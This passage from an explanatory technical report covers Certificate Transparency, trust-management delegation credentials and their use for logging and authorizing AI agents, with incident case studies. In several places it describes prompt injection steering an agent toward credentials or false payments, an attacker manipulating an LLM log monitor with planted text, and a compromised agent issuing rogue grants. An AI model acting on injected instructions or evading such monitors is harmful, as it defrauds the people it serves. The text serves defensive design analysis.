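A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier signed root. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday, when its root was H(q₁ ‖ p₃). The proof consists of three hashes, q₁, p₃ and p₄. The checker combines q₁ and p₃ to reproduce yesterday's root, then uses all three to reproduce today's. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first six certificates, no set of three hashes would reproduce both roots.

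### The signed timestamp

Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends the log operators a draft with the same contents. Each operator replies with a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA usually puts these timestamps in the finished certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require timestamps from at least two logs, chosen from a list of seven or eight that the browser trusts (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*).

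None of the browsers examined asks for an inclusion proof. The request would take time and reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. The browser therefore relies on the operator to add the certificate as promised. A dishonest operator could sign a timestamp and never add the certificate. It could also keep two versions of the log and include the false certificate in only one.

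CT directly prevents very little. Log operators do not check who controls a domain, so an intruder with a CA's key could still log a false certificate, collect the timestamps and use it. But logging the certificate would publish evidence of the attack, and the main browsers would reject it if he didn't log it. People using those browsers could therefore be reassured that no certificates under eMudhra's weak keys appeared in the logs.

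Detection depends on monitors, who download new log entries and search them for particular domain names. A domain's owner can do this or hire a company to do it. Accountability, the ability to show who broke the rules, comes from the CA's signature on the logged certificate, which the CA cannot easily disown.

### When the evidence identifies the culprit

Treitz and Künnemann tested how far this accountability extends. They modelled CT in Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists, assuming nobody can break the cryptography. In their model, CAs, log operators and monitors could all be dishonest. They required the evidence to identify everyone responsible for a false certificate and nobody else.

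CT meets this standard for CAs if the logs and the monitor are honest, but not if only the monitor is. In that case, a corrupt CA can issue a false certificate, and log operators working with it can sign the timestamps and hide the entry from the monitor. If at least one of the logs that signed the timestamps is honest, the monitor will find the certificate there.

However, an attacker can choose which logs to use. If browsers trust seven logs and require timestamps from two, the attacker needs two dishonest operators, so browser users are safe only if at least six of the seven operators are honest, or at least do not collude. With eight logs, at least seven operators must meet that condition.

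An additional check in Chrome removes the need to trust the operators. Some users agree to send Google a random selection of the certificates and timestamps they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain them. The chance of discovery grows with the number of participating browsers that see a false certificate. If each browser had a 0.1% chance of reporting the certificate, an attack on one participating user would probably go undetected, but an attack on 10,000 would almost certainly be detected. The check is therefore much better at catching mass interception, such as the one in Iran in 2011, than an attack on a single person.

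Treitz and Künnemann also examined a proposal in which browsers share signed roots instead of certificates. Sharing roots can expose a log operator who shows different people different logs, but it cannot show whether a CA was involved, because the signed roots do not contain the CA's signature.

The model leaves out revocation. CT doesn't require logs to record revocations, so a revoked certificate's entry can look the same as a good one's. Researchers have proposed adding revocations to the logs, but for now a monitor who finds a false certificate has to report it and rely on CAs and browser makers, whose methods of revoking certificates are slow and incomplete.

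For CT as browsers use it today, the proofs that it exposes dishonest CAs also assume that the monitor knows which certificates the domain's owner requested and acts when it finds any other. If the monitor finds a false certificate and does nothing, the system fails. Treitz and Künnemann sketched an extension that would remove the need to trust the monitor. The monitor would give browsers signed receipts for what it has seen, and a domain owner who later discovered the false certificate could use a receipt to show that the monitor had ignored it.

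### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites' addresses. Devices that encrypt these lookups often connect directly to 1.1.1.1, so the service's certificate has to include that address as well as a domain name. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025.

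Anyone who had the private key for one of these certificates and could intercept a device's traffic could have impersonated the service to that device, if the device trusted Fina. Microsoft's trust store included Fina by default, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not.

Fina put the certificates in public logs and revoked five of them within about half an hour. It revoked four more after 19 to 42 days. The other three were still valid in September 2025, when outsiders noticed the problem, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first certificate.

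On 1 September someone posted about a suspicious certificate on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare received reports through its vulnerability programme on 2 September and early on 3 September, but its staff misclassified both. Later on 3 September Youfu Zhang (2025) described the three valid certificates in *Incident Report*, posted on a Mozilla mailing list. Cloudflare's engineers replied within 34 minutes and contacted Fina and Microsoft soon afterwards. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked them the next morning.

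Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had been testing the issuing process on the live system and had entered the wrong addresses. The iTnews article *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports a similar explanation from Fina. Fina also said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this. It found no sign of misuse, but admitted that it has no reliable way to detect someone intercepting traffic close to a user.

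Cloudflare was unusually well placed to catch the certificates because it operates CT logs and offers a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains, but it described three failures in its own monitoring. The alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Even with that coverage, staff could not have reviewed every alert because Cloudflare had so many names and certificates, and it had not built adequate filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had also left them off for some of its domains.

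It was also lucky that Fina logged the certificates at all. Most software that looks up addresses does not require CT timestamps, so the certificates would have worked there without being in any log, and an attacker would have had no reason to log them.

Once people knew where to look, they could find suspicious certificates in the logs without access to Fina's systems. Within two days, participants in the discussion that Zhang started had found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for addresses that exist only inside private networks.

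### Logs of what agents do

Several designs apply the same idea to agents. *Right to History* (2026) records agent actions in a Merkle log and compares this with how CT logs certificates. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging an agent's lineage, the chain of earlier actions and approvals that led to a request. Each agent signs a record of what it did and adds it to the log. Before another agent acts on the result, it checks the signatures and inclusion proofs for the earlier steps.

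The sample record is for an action called "approve_invoice". It gives the agent's identity, the time, and a hash of details such as the policy version, but has no field for the supplier, the amount or the account number. This protects confidential information. It also means someone reading the log could confirm that an agent approved an invoice but not whether the invoice was false.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a way to preserve evidence about messages between organisations. Each message is stored with the sender's signature, a proof that the message is in a log and, where the rules require it, a chain of signed grants showing that the sender could act for someone else. An auditor can check this bundle years later without access to either organisation's systems. In tests with synthetic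 healthcare messages, the verifier rejected all 17 faulty bundles under the strictest settings. The paper states that an accepted bundle does not show that the action was correct, and it excludes prompt injection from the threats considered.

A log can also be intact but incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the company's mail gateway lists four. The log passes every cryptographic check because a hash chain protects existing entries but cannot reveal one that nobody wrote. They prove that if only the agent's operator writes the records, no sound audit can confirm that every action followed the rules.

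*Hearsay* (2026) found such a gap in practice. In one unmodified run of the coding agent SWE-agent, a ledger kept outside the agent's software contained four messages, while the software's own record contained only the last two. Zhao and colleagues also cite its tests with deliberate errors, in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications and the outside ledger flagged them all.

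CT deals with omissions by having browsers refuse unlogged certificates. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) does something similar by keeping an agent's credentials in a separate component, which writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a call. The agent cannot use those credentials without leaving a record, but an action that needs no credential, such as editing a local file, can still go unrecorded.

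*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A compromised agent cannot forge these receipts, but a dishonest log operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would verify. Figuera also reports that no services had adopted the system in 2026 and that they have little incentive to do so.

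The encryption protects the owner's business, but it also means that only the owner could notice a suspicious payment in Figuera's log. In the Fina case, a stranger found the certificates because anyone could read them.

### "Did I request this?"

When Cloudflare finally looked at the Fina certificates, it could tell at once that they were false, without knowing why Fina had issued them or what anyone planned to do with them. A domain owner knows which certificates it requested, and a program can compare that list with the log, but Cloudflare had not set up the comparison properly.

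A monitor of agent instructions often has no such list. Suppose the company in the invoice example logs everything its agent does, and its payment system refuses any request that is not in the log. After the fraud, the log contains the finance manager's signed instruction, the agent's grant, the approval of the invoice and the payment. Every entry is genuine, and the manager would confirm to a monitor that she ordered the agent to pay the month's invoices.

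To find the fraud, the monitor needs the account number and something to compare it with, such as the company's register of suppliers' accounts. If the log includes the number, a program can spot the mismatch. But the payment verifier could have made the same comparison earlier and stopped the payment.

The supplier could also say whether the account is its own. It is in the same position as a domain owner, because the fraud uses its name. However, the company would have to show its payments to the supplier, and the answer might come too late. Discovering a false certificate after a week still prevents further use of it, but a fraudster can empty a bank account within hours.

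For other entries, the monitor has nothing to look up. If Rajagopalan and Rao's planted sentence led an agent to look for credentials, the log would contain a signed prompt linked to the user's real request. A monitor would have to know the task well enough to judge whether searching for credentials made sense as part of it. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that such records can't settle whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", or whether a person who approved an action understood it.

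A language model could monitor the log and flag odd entries. It would catch some attacks, but an attacker who can plant text in an agent's instructions could try to influence the monitor when it reads the same text in the log.

### Keys and grants in the log

The comparison with CT works much better for agents' credentials. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties each agent's identity to a domain name. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues the agent's certificates and records each later change in a public log. A company can watch the log for its own domain and check whether it registered each agent that appears. If a fraudster persuaded the authority to register an agent in the company's name, the company could recognize the false entry without judging anything the agent had done.

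Grants can be logged in the same way. If the log contains a grant for €500,000 in the finance manager's name, she can say whether she signed it. A company could also log short-lived permits like AGENTCAP's and compare them with the policy engine's records. This would expose a thief who signed permits with a stolen copy of the engine's key, if the gateway refused unlogged permits and the thief could not alter the engine's records.

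The table shows how the question changes with the kind of entry.

| Log entry | Question for the monitor | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Website certificate | Did we request it? | The owner's list of requests |
| New agent identity | Did we register it? | The company's list of agents |
| Grant signed by a person | Did she sign it? | Her own records |
| Payment to a supplier | Is this the supplier's account? | An accurate register, or the supplier |
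| Grant from one agent to another | Did the task need it? | Often, knowledge of the task |
| Prompt an agent wrote for itself | Was it a sensible step? | Judgment about the task |

Someone has to do even the easy checks. An agent system could produce thousands of permits a day, so the company would have to automate the comparison and make sure that staff acted on the few mismatches. Cloudflare had the expertise and the tools, but it still left some alerts off because of noise.

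The manager's answer is also less informative than it seems. If she approved the €500,000 grant out of habit or because a false invoice convinced her, she can still truthfully say she signed it. When her agent passes part of its authority to a second agent, she may never have seen the second grant, and can confirm only that she authorized the first agent to delegate. The rules of delegation determine whether the second grant stayed within what she allowed.

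## Delegation: signing authority instead of identity

The fourth premise is that the signer had the authority to give the order and delegated no more authority than it had. A certificate that names the finance manager establishes neither. The company's verifier also needs a record of what she may do, such as a table of staff and their spending limits, but that table doesn't help once she delegates the work to an agent and that agent delegates part of it to another.

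Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, complained that the certificates of their day only helped an application establish the signer's name. They listed seven steps for handling a signed request. The application checks the signatures, confirms that the certificates are unrevoked, finds a path to a trusted issuer and extracts the signer's name. Then it looks up the name in a database of permitted actions, decides whether local policy allows the request, and proceeds if everything is in order. The developers of each application have to write the last three steps themselves, and a mistake in the database can do as much harm as a false certificate.

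Their alternative, which they called trust management, uses credentials that tie a key directly to the actions its holder may perform. The application checks the signatures and any revocations, then hands the request, the credentials and its local policy to a general-purpose program, and proceeds if the program approves.

### PolicyMaker and KeyNote

Blaze and his co-authors built a prototype called PolicyMaker, which checks whether a set of credentials justifies an action under a local policy. Each policy statement or credential attaches a filter to one or more keys, where a filter is a small program that accepts or rejects a proposed action. PolicyMaker approves a request if it finds a chain from the local policy to the requesting key on which every filter accepts the action.

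One example is a key that can sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorized key countersigns. The seller's software doesn't need either signer's name or job title. A policy can also accept one issuer's credentials for small transactions and require a more reliable issuer for large ones, which limits the loss if one issuer fails.

A later system, KeyNote, gave policies and credentials a common language. Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, call each statement in it an assertion. An assertion names who grants the authority, who receives it and under what conditions. The chain starts from a special party called POLICY, which may do anything and represents the verifier's owner. In the invoice example, the company might have these two assertions:

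| Grantor | Recipient | Conditions | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICY | The manager's key | Supplier payments up to €50,000 | Not needed, because the company stores it locally |
| The manager's key | Agent A's key | Payments to listed suppliers up to €5,000 | The manager's |

When agent A asks to pay €3,000 to a listed supplier, the payment system describes the request as names and values, such as "amount = 3000". KeyNote approves the request because it meets both sets of conditions.

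KeyNote never becomes more permissive when an assertion is missing. If the network loses the manager's grant, the payment system refuses agent A's request, so an attacker can't create authority by blocking assertions. But this property, called monotonicity, also rules out signed assertions that withdraw an earlier grant, because losing one would restore the grant. Revocation therefore has to happen outside the set of assertions, and an attacker who blocks revocation messages may still benefit.

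KeyNote also attaches no meaning to the names and values. The people who write the policies and those who write the payment software have to agree on what they mean. Suppose the manager's assertion limits the amount to 500,000, meaning cents (€5,000), but the payment software reports amounts in euros. Agent A could then pay €500,000 with all signatures valid and all conditions met.

### Local names

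SPKI/SDSI, a design from the same period, combined the Simple Public Key Infrastructure and Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure projects. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) argues that applications almost never base a decision on the spelling of a name. Names are also unique only within small groups, so a stranger's name on a certificate meant for worldwide use may not identify anyone.

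In SPKI/SDSI, each key holder defines names for its own use, as people do in an address book. If the company defines "V" as a certain supplier's key, another company can still use "V" for someone else. Names can also be chained. If the company calls its bank's key "bank", and the bank defines "fraud desk" as the key of its fraud desk, the company can refer to the bank's fraud desk without obtaining that key itself.

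Local names would have stopped the second "Stripe, Inc" from fooling a customer who had entered the right key under "Stripe" at the start.

SPKI grants can give authority directly to a key, without using a name. Ellison and colleagues point out that if one certificate gives authority to a name and another ties the name to a key, an attacker who subverts either issuer can gain the authority. When the authority goes directly to a key, a name is needed only for logs or for tracing the holder after wrongdoing. An intruder like the one who breached DigiNotar could still issue a certificate in the manager's name, but that certificate would not authorize payments.

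### How two grants combine

An SPKI verifier turns each grant into five fields, written ⟨I, S, D, A, V⟩. *I* is the issuer's key and *S* is the subject, who receives the authority. *D* says whether the subject may delegate, *A* is the authority itself, and *V* is the period of validity. Two grants combine by the rule

⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ → ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩

provided that S₁ = I₂, D₁ is true and neither intersection is empty. In words, the recipient of one grant must have issued the other and must have had permission to delegate.

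Suppose the manager lets agent A pay listed suppliers up to €5,000 per payment until 31 December, and lets it delegate. Agent A then lets agent B pay supplier V, who is on the list, up to €8,000 until 15 January.

| Field | Manager's grant to A | A's grant to B | Combined grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Manager | Agent A | Manager |
| Subject | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B |
| May delegate | Yes | No | No |
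| Payee | Any listed supplier | V | V |
| Limit per payment | €5,000 | €8,000 | €5,000 |
| Last day | 31 December | 15 January | 31 December |

Agent B can pay V up to €5,000 until 31 December. The extra €3,000 and fifteen days in A's grant have no effect, because A never had them. Also applying the company's €50,000 limit for the manager doesn't change the result. As with the policies in Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated prompts, authority can only narrow along the chain.

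If the manager had not let A delegate, the two grants would not combine and B could not pay anyone. But A could still lend B its private key, or sign whatever requests B sent it. Some members of the group that designed SPKI wanted no control over delegation, since a ban might only encourage people to share keys. Others wanted to limit the number of handovers. The group settled on a yes-or-no field, partly because nobody can predict how many handovers a task will need.

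A maximum depth would not have prevented authority from spreading either, because the holder of a grant can pass it to any number of recipients. If A gives fifty agents the right to make payments of up to €5,000 to V, each grant respects the manager's limit, but together the agents can pay €250,000 at a time. B alone could also make repeated €5,000 payments.

Intersection can't enforce a total because the verifier checks each request separately. The company needs to check every payment against a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that does this. Before issuing a single-use credential for an action, the protocol reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit in one indivisible step.

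### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within its authority and still use it for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

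The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

A capability removes the ambiguity because it both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes its statistics using a separate capability from Tymshare. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name doesn't grant access to it.

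This solution assumes that the deputy uses each capability for its proper purpose. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, and its programmers could decide which capability it used for statistics. A language model with capabilities for both supplier invoices and payroll might follow instructions in an email and send the payroll to a supplier. Capabilities protect such an agent only if the surrounding software gives it only those it needs for the current task and has a separate agent, without access to payroll, answer the supplier's emails.

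### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) brought similar ideas to web services. A macaroon is a token that gives its holder access subject to a list of conditions, called caveats. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add caveats and pass it on without contacting the service that created it.

The construction uses HMAC, a standard keyed hash. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and gives it to the manager, who adds her conditions for A. Agent A then adds its own for B:

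s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "listed suppliers; up to €5,000; until 31 December")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "supplier V; up to €8,000; until 15 January")

Each result becomes the key for the next step. Agent B receives the identifier, both sets of conditions and s₂. B can't remove the manager's or A's conditions, because it would need an earlier value, which it can't compute from s₂. The payment service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the last value matches. It then tests every condition against the request. A payment of €6,000 to V meets A's condition but fails the manager's. The outcome is the same as in SPKI, without computing an intersection.

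A caveat can also require evidence from another service, such as proof that the user is still logged in or that a fraud-detection service has approved the request. The holder must obtain a second macaroon from that service and present both. The company could use such a caveat to require confirmation of the account number from its register of suppliers' accounts before each payment.

Macaroons reduce the risk of a confused deputy because a program can present the customer's macaroon with the customer's request, instead of relying on its own general permissions. But like a cookie, a macaroon works for anyone who steals it unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or user. Checking a macaroon also requires K, and anyone who knows K could forge a macaroon without any caveats, so only the service that created it can check it. An outside auditor or a second bank would need public-key signatures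 to check delegations.

### A false invoice within the limit

Delegation can stop the fraudster who changed the account number. If the manager's grant defines V by the account in the company's own register, agent B has no authority to pay any other account.

Suppose instead that V, or a criminal who has broken into V's billing system, sends an invoice for €4,800 for goods that never arrived, payable to V's real account. Agent B requests the payment. The payee is V, the amount is under €5,000 and the date is before 31 December, so KeyNote, SPKI and macaroons would all approve it. B does have the authority to request it, because the manager was entitled to order supplier payments and neither agent received more authority than its grantor had. The fourth premise therefore holds, even though the company pays a false invoice.

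The grant does limit the damage, because the payment is at most €5,000 and goes to a known supplier, from whom the company may be able to recover it. The company could also require a signed delivery record from its warehouse, so that V would need a false delivery record as well as a false invoice. But the verifier can check only conditions that someone thought of in advance, and those checks depend on someone keeping the records accurate.

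### Authenticated delegation

Designers of agent systems have adapted these ideas, though their designs differ in how much a verifier checks and how much it only records. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons. The user logs in to an OpenID provider and registers the agent there. The provider supplies an ID token with information about the user, and the user issues a delegation token that authorizes the agent to do certain tasks. An online service can verify both tokens with the provider.

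Before the agent acts, the service can therefore confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent and check which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed. For a flight purchase, South and colleagues suggest that the booking service store the credit card and enforce a spending limit, so the user doesn't have to put the card number in the agent's prompt.

The delegation credential can also describe the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal assumes it can use the whole patient record. The agent can read only text, so it misses a specialist's comments in a video and gives an incomplete recommendation. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked for human review. The statement helps only if the portal's developers have written a rule that uses it.

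South and colleagues propose a framework that existing services could adopt without replacing their login systems. It also carries the risks of relying on an outside issuer. An attacker who controlled the OpenID provider might register a rogue agent in a user's name, much as an intruder who breaks into a CA can issue a certificate for a fake website.

### Human Delegation Provenance

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance, a signed token that travels with a task. The token identifies the person who authorized the task and contains a plain-language statement of intent, an expiry time and a session identifier. It can also list the permitted tools and a maximum number of handovers. Each time an agent takes on part of the task, the token gains an entry, called a hop, with the agent's identifier and a summary of what the agent intends to do. Each hop's signature covers the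 original token and all earlier hops, so nobody without the signing key can alter or remove a hop unnoticed.

A recipient makes seven checks:

1. The version of the protocol is supported.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The signature on the original authorization is valid.
4. The hops are numbered without gaps or duplicates.
5. The signature on every hop is valid.
6. The number of hops is within the maximum.
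7. The token belongs to the current session.

None of these seven checks compares the requested action with what the person authorized. If the token's scope is "pay V up to €5,000" and agent B requests a payment of €50,000 to someone else, the token still passes all seven. Dalugoda acknowledges that "HDP provides the record, not the enforcement", and leaves enforcement to other software. HDP also has no rule of attenuation. The original scope stays in the token unchanged, and agent A has no field for giving B less authority than A has.

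In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop in the record, so a valid signature shows that someone with that key recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. If the agents hold copies of the key to add hops, any of them could forge the whole chain. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. Even then, a prompt injection could lead an agent to sign a misleading summary of its own action.

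In return, HDP is easy to run. A recipient needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, and Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds. Few deployed systems sign even their requests. In a 2025 survey of 30 agent systems cited in the paper, only ChatGPT Agent did.

### Delegation receipts

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the verifier check much more. It is an internet-draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. This draft is one person's work in progress and expires on 15 December 2026.

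The user signs a receipt before the agent starts. It lists allowed and denied actions, prohibitions that the agent's operator can't override, and a time window. It also contains a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. The software publishes the receipt in an append-only log, and the agent can't begin until the log confirms the entry.

Before each action, the verifier runs up to fifteen checks, some of which apply only if the receipt contains the relevant field. They cover revocation, the signature, the time, the permitted actions and the prohibitions. The verifier also hashes the operator's current instructions and refuses the action if they have changed since the user signed. Optional checks detect a change of model or tools. Auditors can read the operator's instructions in plain text, but no check tests whether those instructions suit the user's purpose.

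As an optional check against prompt injection, the user can list trusted sources of instructions, such as "user", and the verifier refuses any action whose instruction came from elsewhere. The check depends on a label that the agent's software attaches to the action. It would not catch the altered invoice, because the instruction to pay comes from the user.

The draft handles grants that exceed the grantor's own authority differently from SPKI. In the worked example, A's grant to B runs until 15 January, but A's own authority ends on 31 December. An SPKI verifier trims the grant to 31 December, while a verifier following the draft rejects it, so B can't pay V until A issues a corrected receipt. Rejection is less convenient but exposes the mistake. The draft also requires each new receipt to allow strictly fewer actions than the one above it, so an agent that may perform only one action can't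 delegate it.

As written, the checking procedure doesn't guarantee attenuation over longer chains. The verifier compares a receipt with its parent but doesn't compare that parent with the receipt above it. Suppose agent A may pay only V and an attacker takes control of it. A logs a receipt that lets agent B pay anyone, and B, also under the attacker's control, issues a narrower one that lets agent C pay the fraudster. When C requests the payment, the verifier confirms that C's receipt is narrower than B's but doesn't check whether B's is wider than A's. The draft forbids A from issuing the receipt it gave B, but an attacker would ignore that rule. The log or another component would have to check each receipt on entry. SPKI avoids the problem because its reduction includes every grant in the chain.

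The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Signed or issued by | What it covers | Checks before the action | Kept mainly as a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | The OpenID provider and the user | The user's identity, the agent's identity and its permissions | Whether the tokens are genuine and permit the request | The agent's stated abilities and limits, unless a service has a rule for them |
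| Human Delegation Provenance | The issuer, for every hop in version 0.1 | The person, the stated intent and the chain of agents | Signatures, expiry, session and number of hops | The intent, the permitted tools and each agent's summary |
| Delegation receipts | The user, then each delegating agent | Allowed and denied actions, time window and hash of the operator's instructions | Up to fifteen conditions, including the permitted actions | The text of the operator's instructions and a log of decisions |

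### Why the web kept its certificates

Khare and Rifkin's *Trust management on the World Wide Web* proposed trust management as a framework for security decisions across the whole web. But by 2014, Birgisson and colleagues found that systems such as SPKI/SDSI had seen little use in online services, which relied almost entirely on simple tokens that work for whoever holds them. They suggested possible reasons, including the overhead of the cryptography, the complexity of the software, and the need for public identities and coordination between organisations, but did not test which mattered most.

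The designs had enough expressive power. Birgisson and colleagues wrote that, compared with SPKI/SDSI, macaroons had "no real advantage other than their efficiency and ease of adoption". They measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating a new RSA key pair. Speed is a weaker objection now than it was in 2014, because newer signature schemes are much faster and a few milliseconds matter little to an agent whose model may take seconds to choose an action.

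Coordination is still difficult. A website owner who obtains an ordinary certificate benefits at once because browsers already accept it, but a KeyNote credential is useless until those who write the credentials and the receiving software agree on what every condition means. Macaroons have met similar resistance despite their simplicity. In slides on their use, Madden (2024) lists an unpopular software library and the lack of a standard as reasons not to adopt them.

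The web also needed less than trust management offered. A browser mainly has to check whether it has reached the site in the address bar, and a certificate with a domain name is enough for that. The user isn't delegating anything, so a language for limits and conditions would have added work without solving a problem users had. Agents that spend money do need such limits, so the web's use of identity certificates is weak evidence that delegation credentials will fail for agents.

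Supporters of trust management tried to work with existing certificates. Ellison and colleagues included rules for translating them into SPKI's format, and *X.509 Key and Signature Encoding for the KeyNote Trust Management System* (Keromytis, 2010) let KeyNote assertions use the web's certificate format directly. At least one operating system, OpenBSD, included KeyNote and documents it in its manual.

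### Writing policies and finding credentials

Someone has to write the limits in every grant, and Ellison and colleagues argue that delegation makes this easier by dividing the work. In their example, a firewall protects American military computers. A central list of everyone allowed through would be enormous, and the Army could not decide who in the Navy belonged on it. With delegation, the firewall stores a single entry for the Secretary of Defense, who delegates to subordinates, and so on down the ranks. Each person makes a small decision about people they know. The drawback is that nobody has a complete list of who can get through.

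Agents make the small decisions harder, because a user may not know which actions a task will require. Nelson thinks some users will likely grant broad permissions to avoid interruptions, while others will start with narrow ones and widen them out of frustration after the agent has stopped several times. He proposes running the agent first in a simulation with invented data, recording what it tries to do, and drafting a grant from that record for the user to approve. This would produce narrower grants than guesswork, but a trial run in an ordinary week would miss an action the agent needs only at the end of the year. The grant would also include any unnecessary action the agent took during the trial, unless the user noticed and removed it.

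A verifier also needs the right chain of credentials, and searching for one in a large unordered collection can be slow. For SPKI/SDSI, Birgisson and colleagues cite a worst case in which the work grows with the cube of the number of certificates. Ellison and colleagues expected such searches to be rare. When the manager authorizes A, she gives A her grant. When A authorizes B, A passes on that grant along with its own. B then presents both in order, so the verifier doesn't have to search.

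An agent that works for several people will collect many such chains and must choose one for each request. Its software has to use only the credentials that came with the task. Searching all the chains for one that permits the action, though convenient, would bring back the confused deputy problem. If an HR manager had also given B access to the payroll, a request in a supplier's email could succeed because the software found the HR manager's grant.

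### Revoking a link in the middle

Suppose that on 10 December the manager learns that an attacker controls agent A, and she revokes A's grant. A's signature on agent B's grant is still mathematically valid, so the verifier must check the status of every grant in the chain, not just B's. An SPKI verifier does this if each grant specifies an online check, because it includes the result of every check when it intersects the validity periods. Once A's grant fails its check, B's authority ends too. This stops any agent the attacker created through A, but it also stops B's legitimate payments until the manager issues B a new grant directly.

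SPKI also restricts when a revocation can take effect. An issuer may not replace a revocation list before it expires, so that all verifiers reach the same answer at any given time. If the company publishes a list each Monday and the manager learns of the attack on a Thursday, the attacker can continue until the revocation takes effect on Monday. Ellison and colleagues tell issuers to base the interval on how long they would let others act on a statement the issuer knows is false. For payments, an issuer can instead require a fresh confirmation for each request.

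The other designs handle the middle link differently. A service can cancel a macaroon by deleting the record of its root key, but this also cancels every macaroon derived from it, including those of agents unrelated to A. The manager can cut off A alone only if she added a caveat for that purpose when she passed the macaroon on. HDP has no revocation and relies on tokens expiring, by default after 24 hours, though Dalugoda recommends minutes where security matters more.

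Nelson's draft lets the person who revokes a receipt choose whether to also revoke its descendants. If she revokes only that receipt, B can keep working, but so can any agent the attacker authorized before the revocation. If she also revokes the descendants, the software has to find every one in the log and revoke it, and an agent may complete a payment before the software revokes its receipt.

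## Valid signatures on malicious software

An attacker who controls an agent can have it sign new grants without copying its key. Similarly, an attacker who can run code on the machine that builds and signs a publisher's programs can produce malware with a valid signature.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. Developers download one of its packages, react-router, about 12 million times a week (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Installing any of them ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The program then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. It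 spread to about 170 packages.

Each of the 84 versions had a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement from the build system about where the package came from. The attestations correctly named TanStack's own repository and release workflow.

TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how this happened. The project used npm's trusted publishing, which replaces a permanent publishing password with a short-lived token. The release workflow, a script that runs on GitHub's machines, gets a new token each time.

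The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code before anyone reviewed it, and the code left altered files in a cache shared with the project's other workflows. About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted someone else's unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, so the attacker's code ran inside it. That code took the publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded the malicious packages directly to npm.

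The attacker did not steal an npm password or edit the release workflow. The first premise was that only the named party can use the signing key, and whether it held depends on who the named party is. The attestations named a workflow, and the packages did come from a run of it. But users took the name to mean TanStack's maintainers, who knew nothing about the packages.

The token's short lifetime gave little protection because the attacker needed only a few minutes. A second accepted change triggered the workflow and ran the attacker's code again, which is why each package had two malicious versions.

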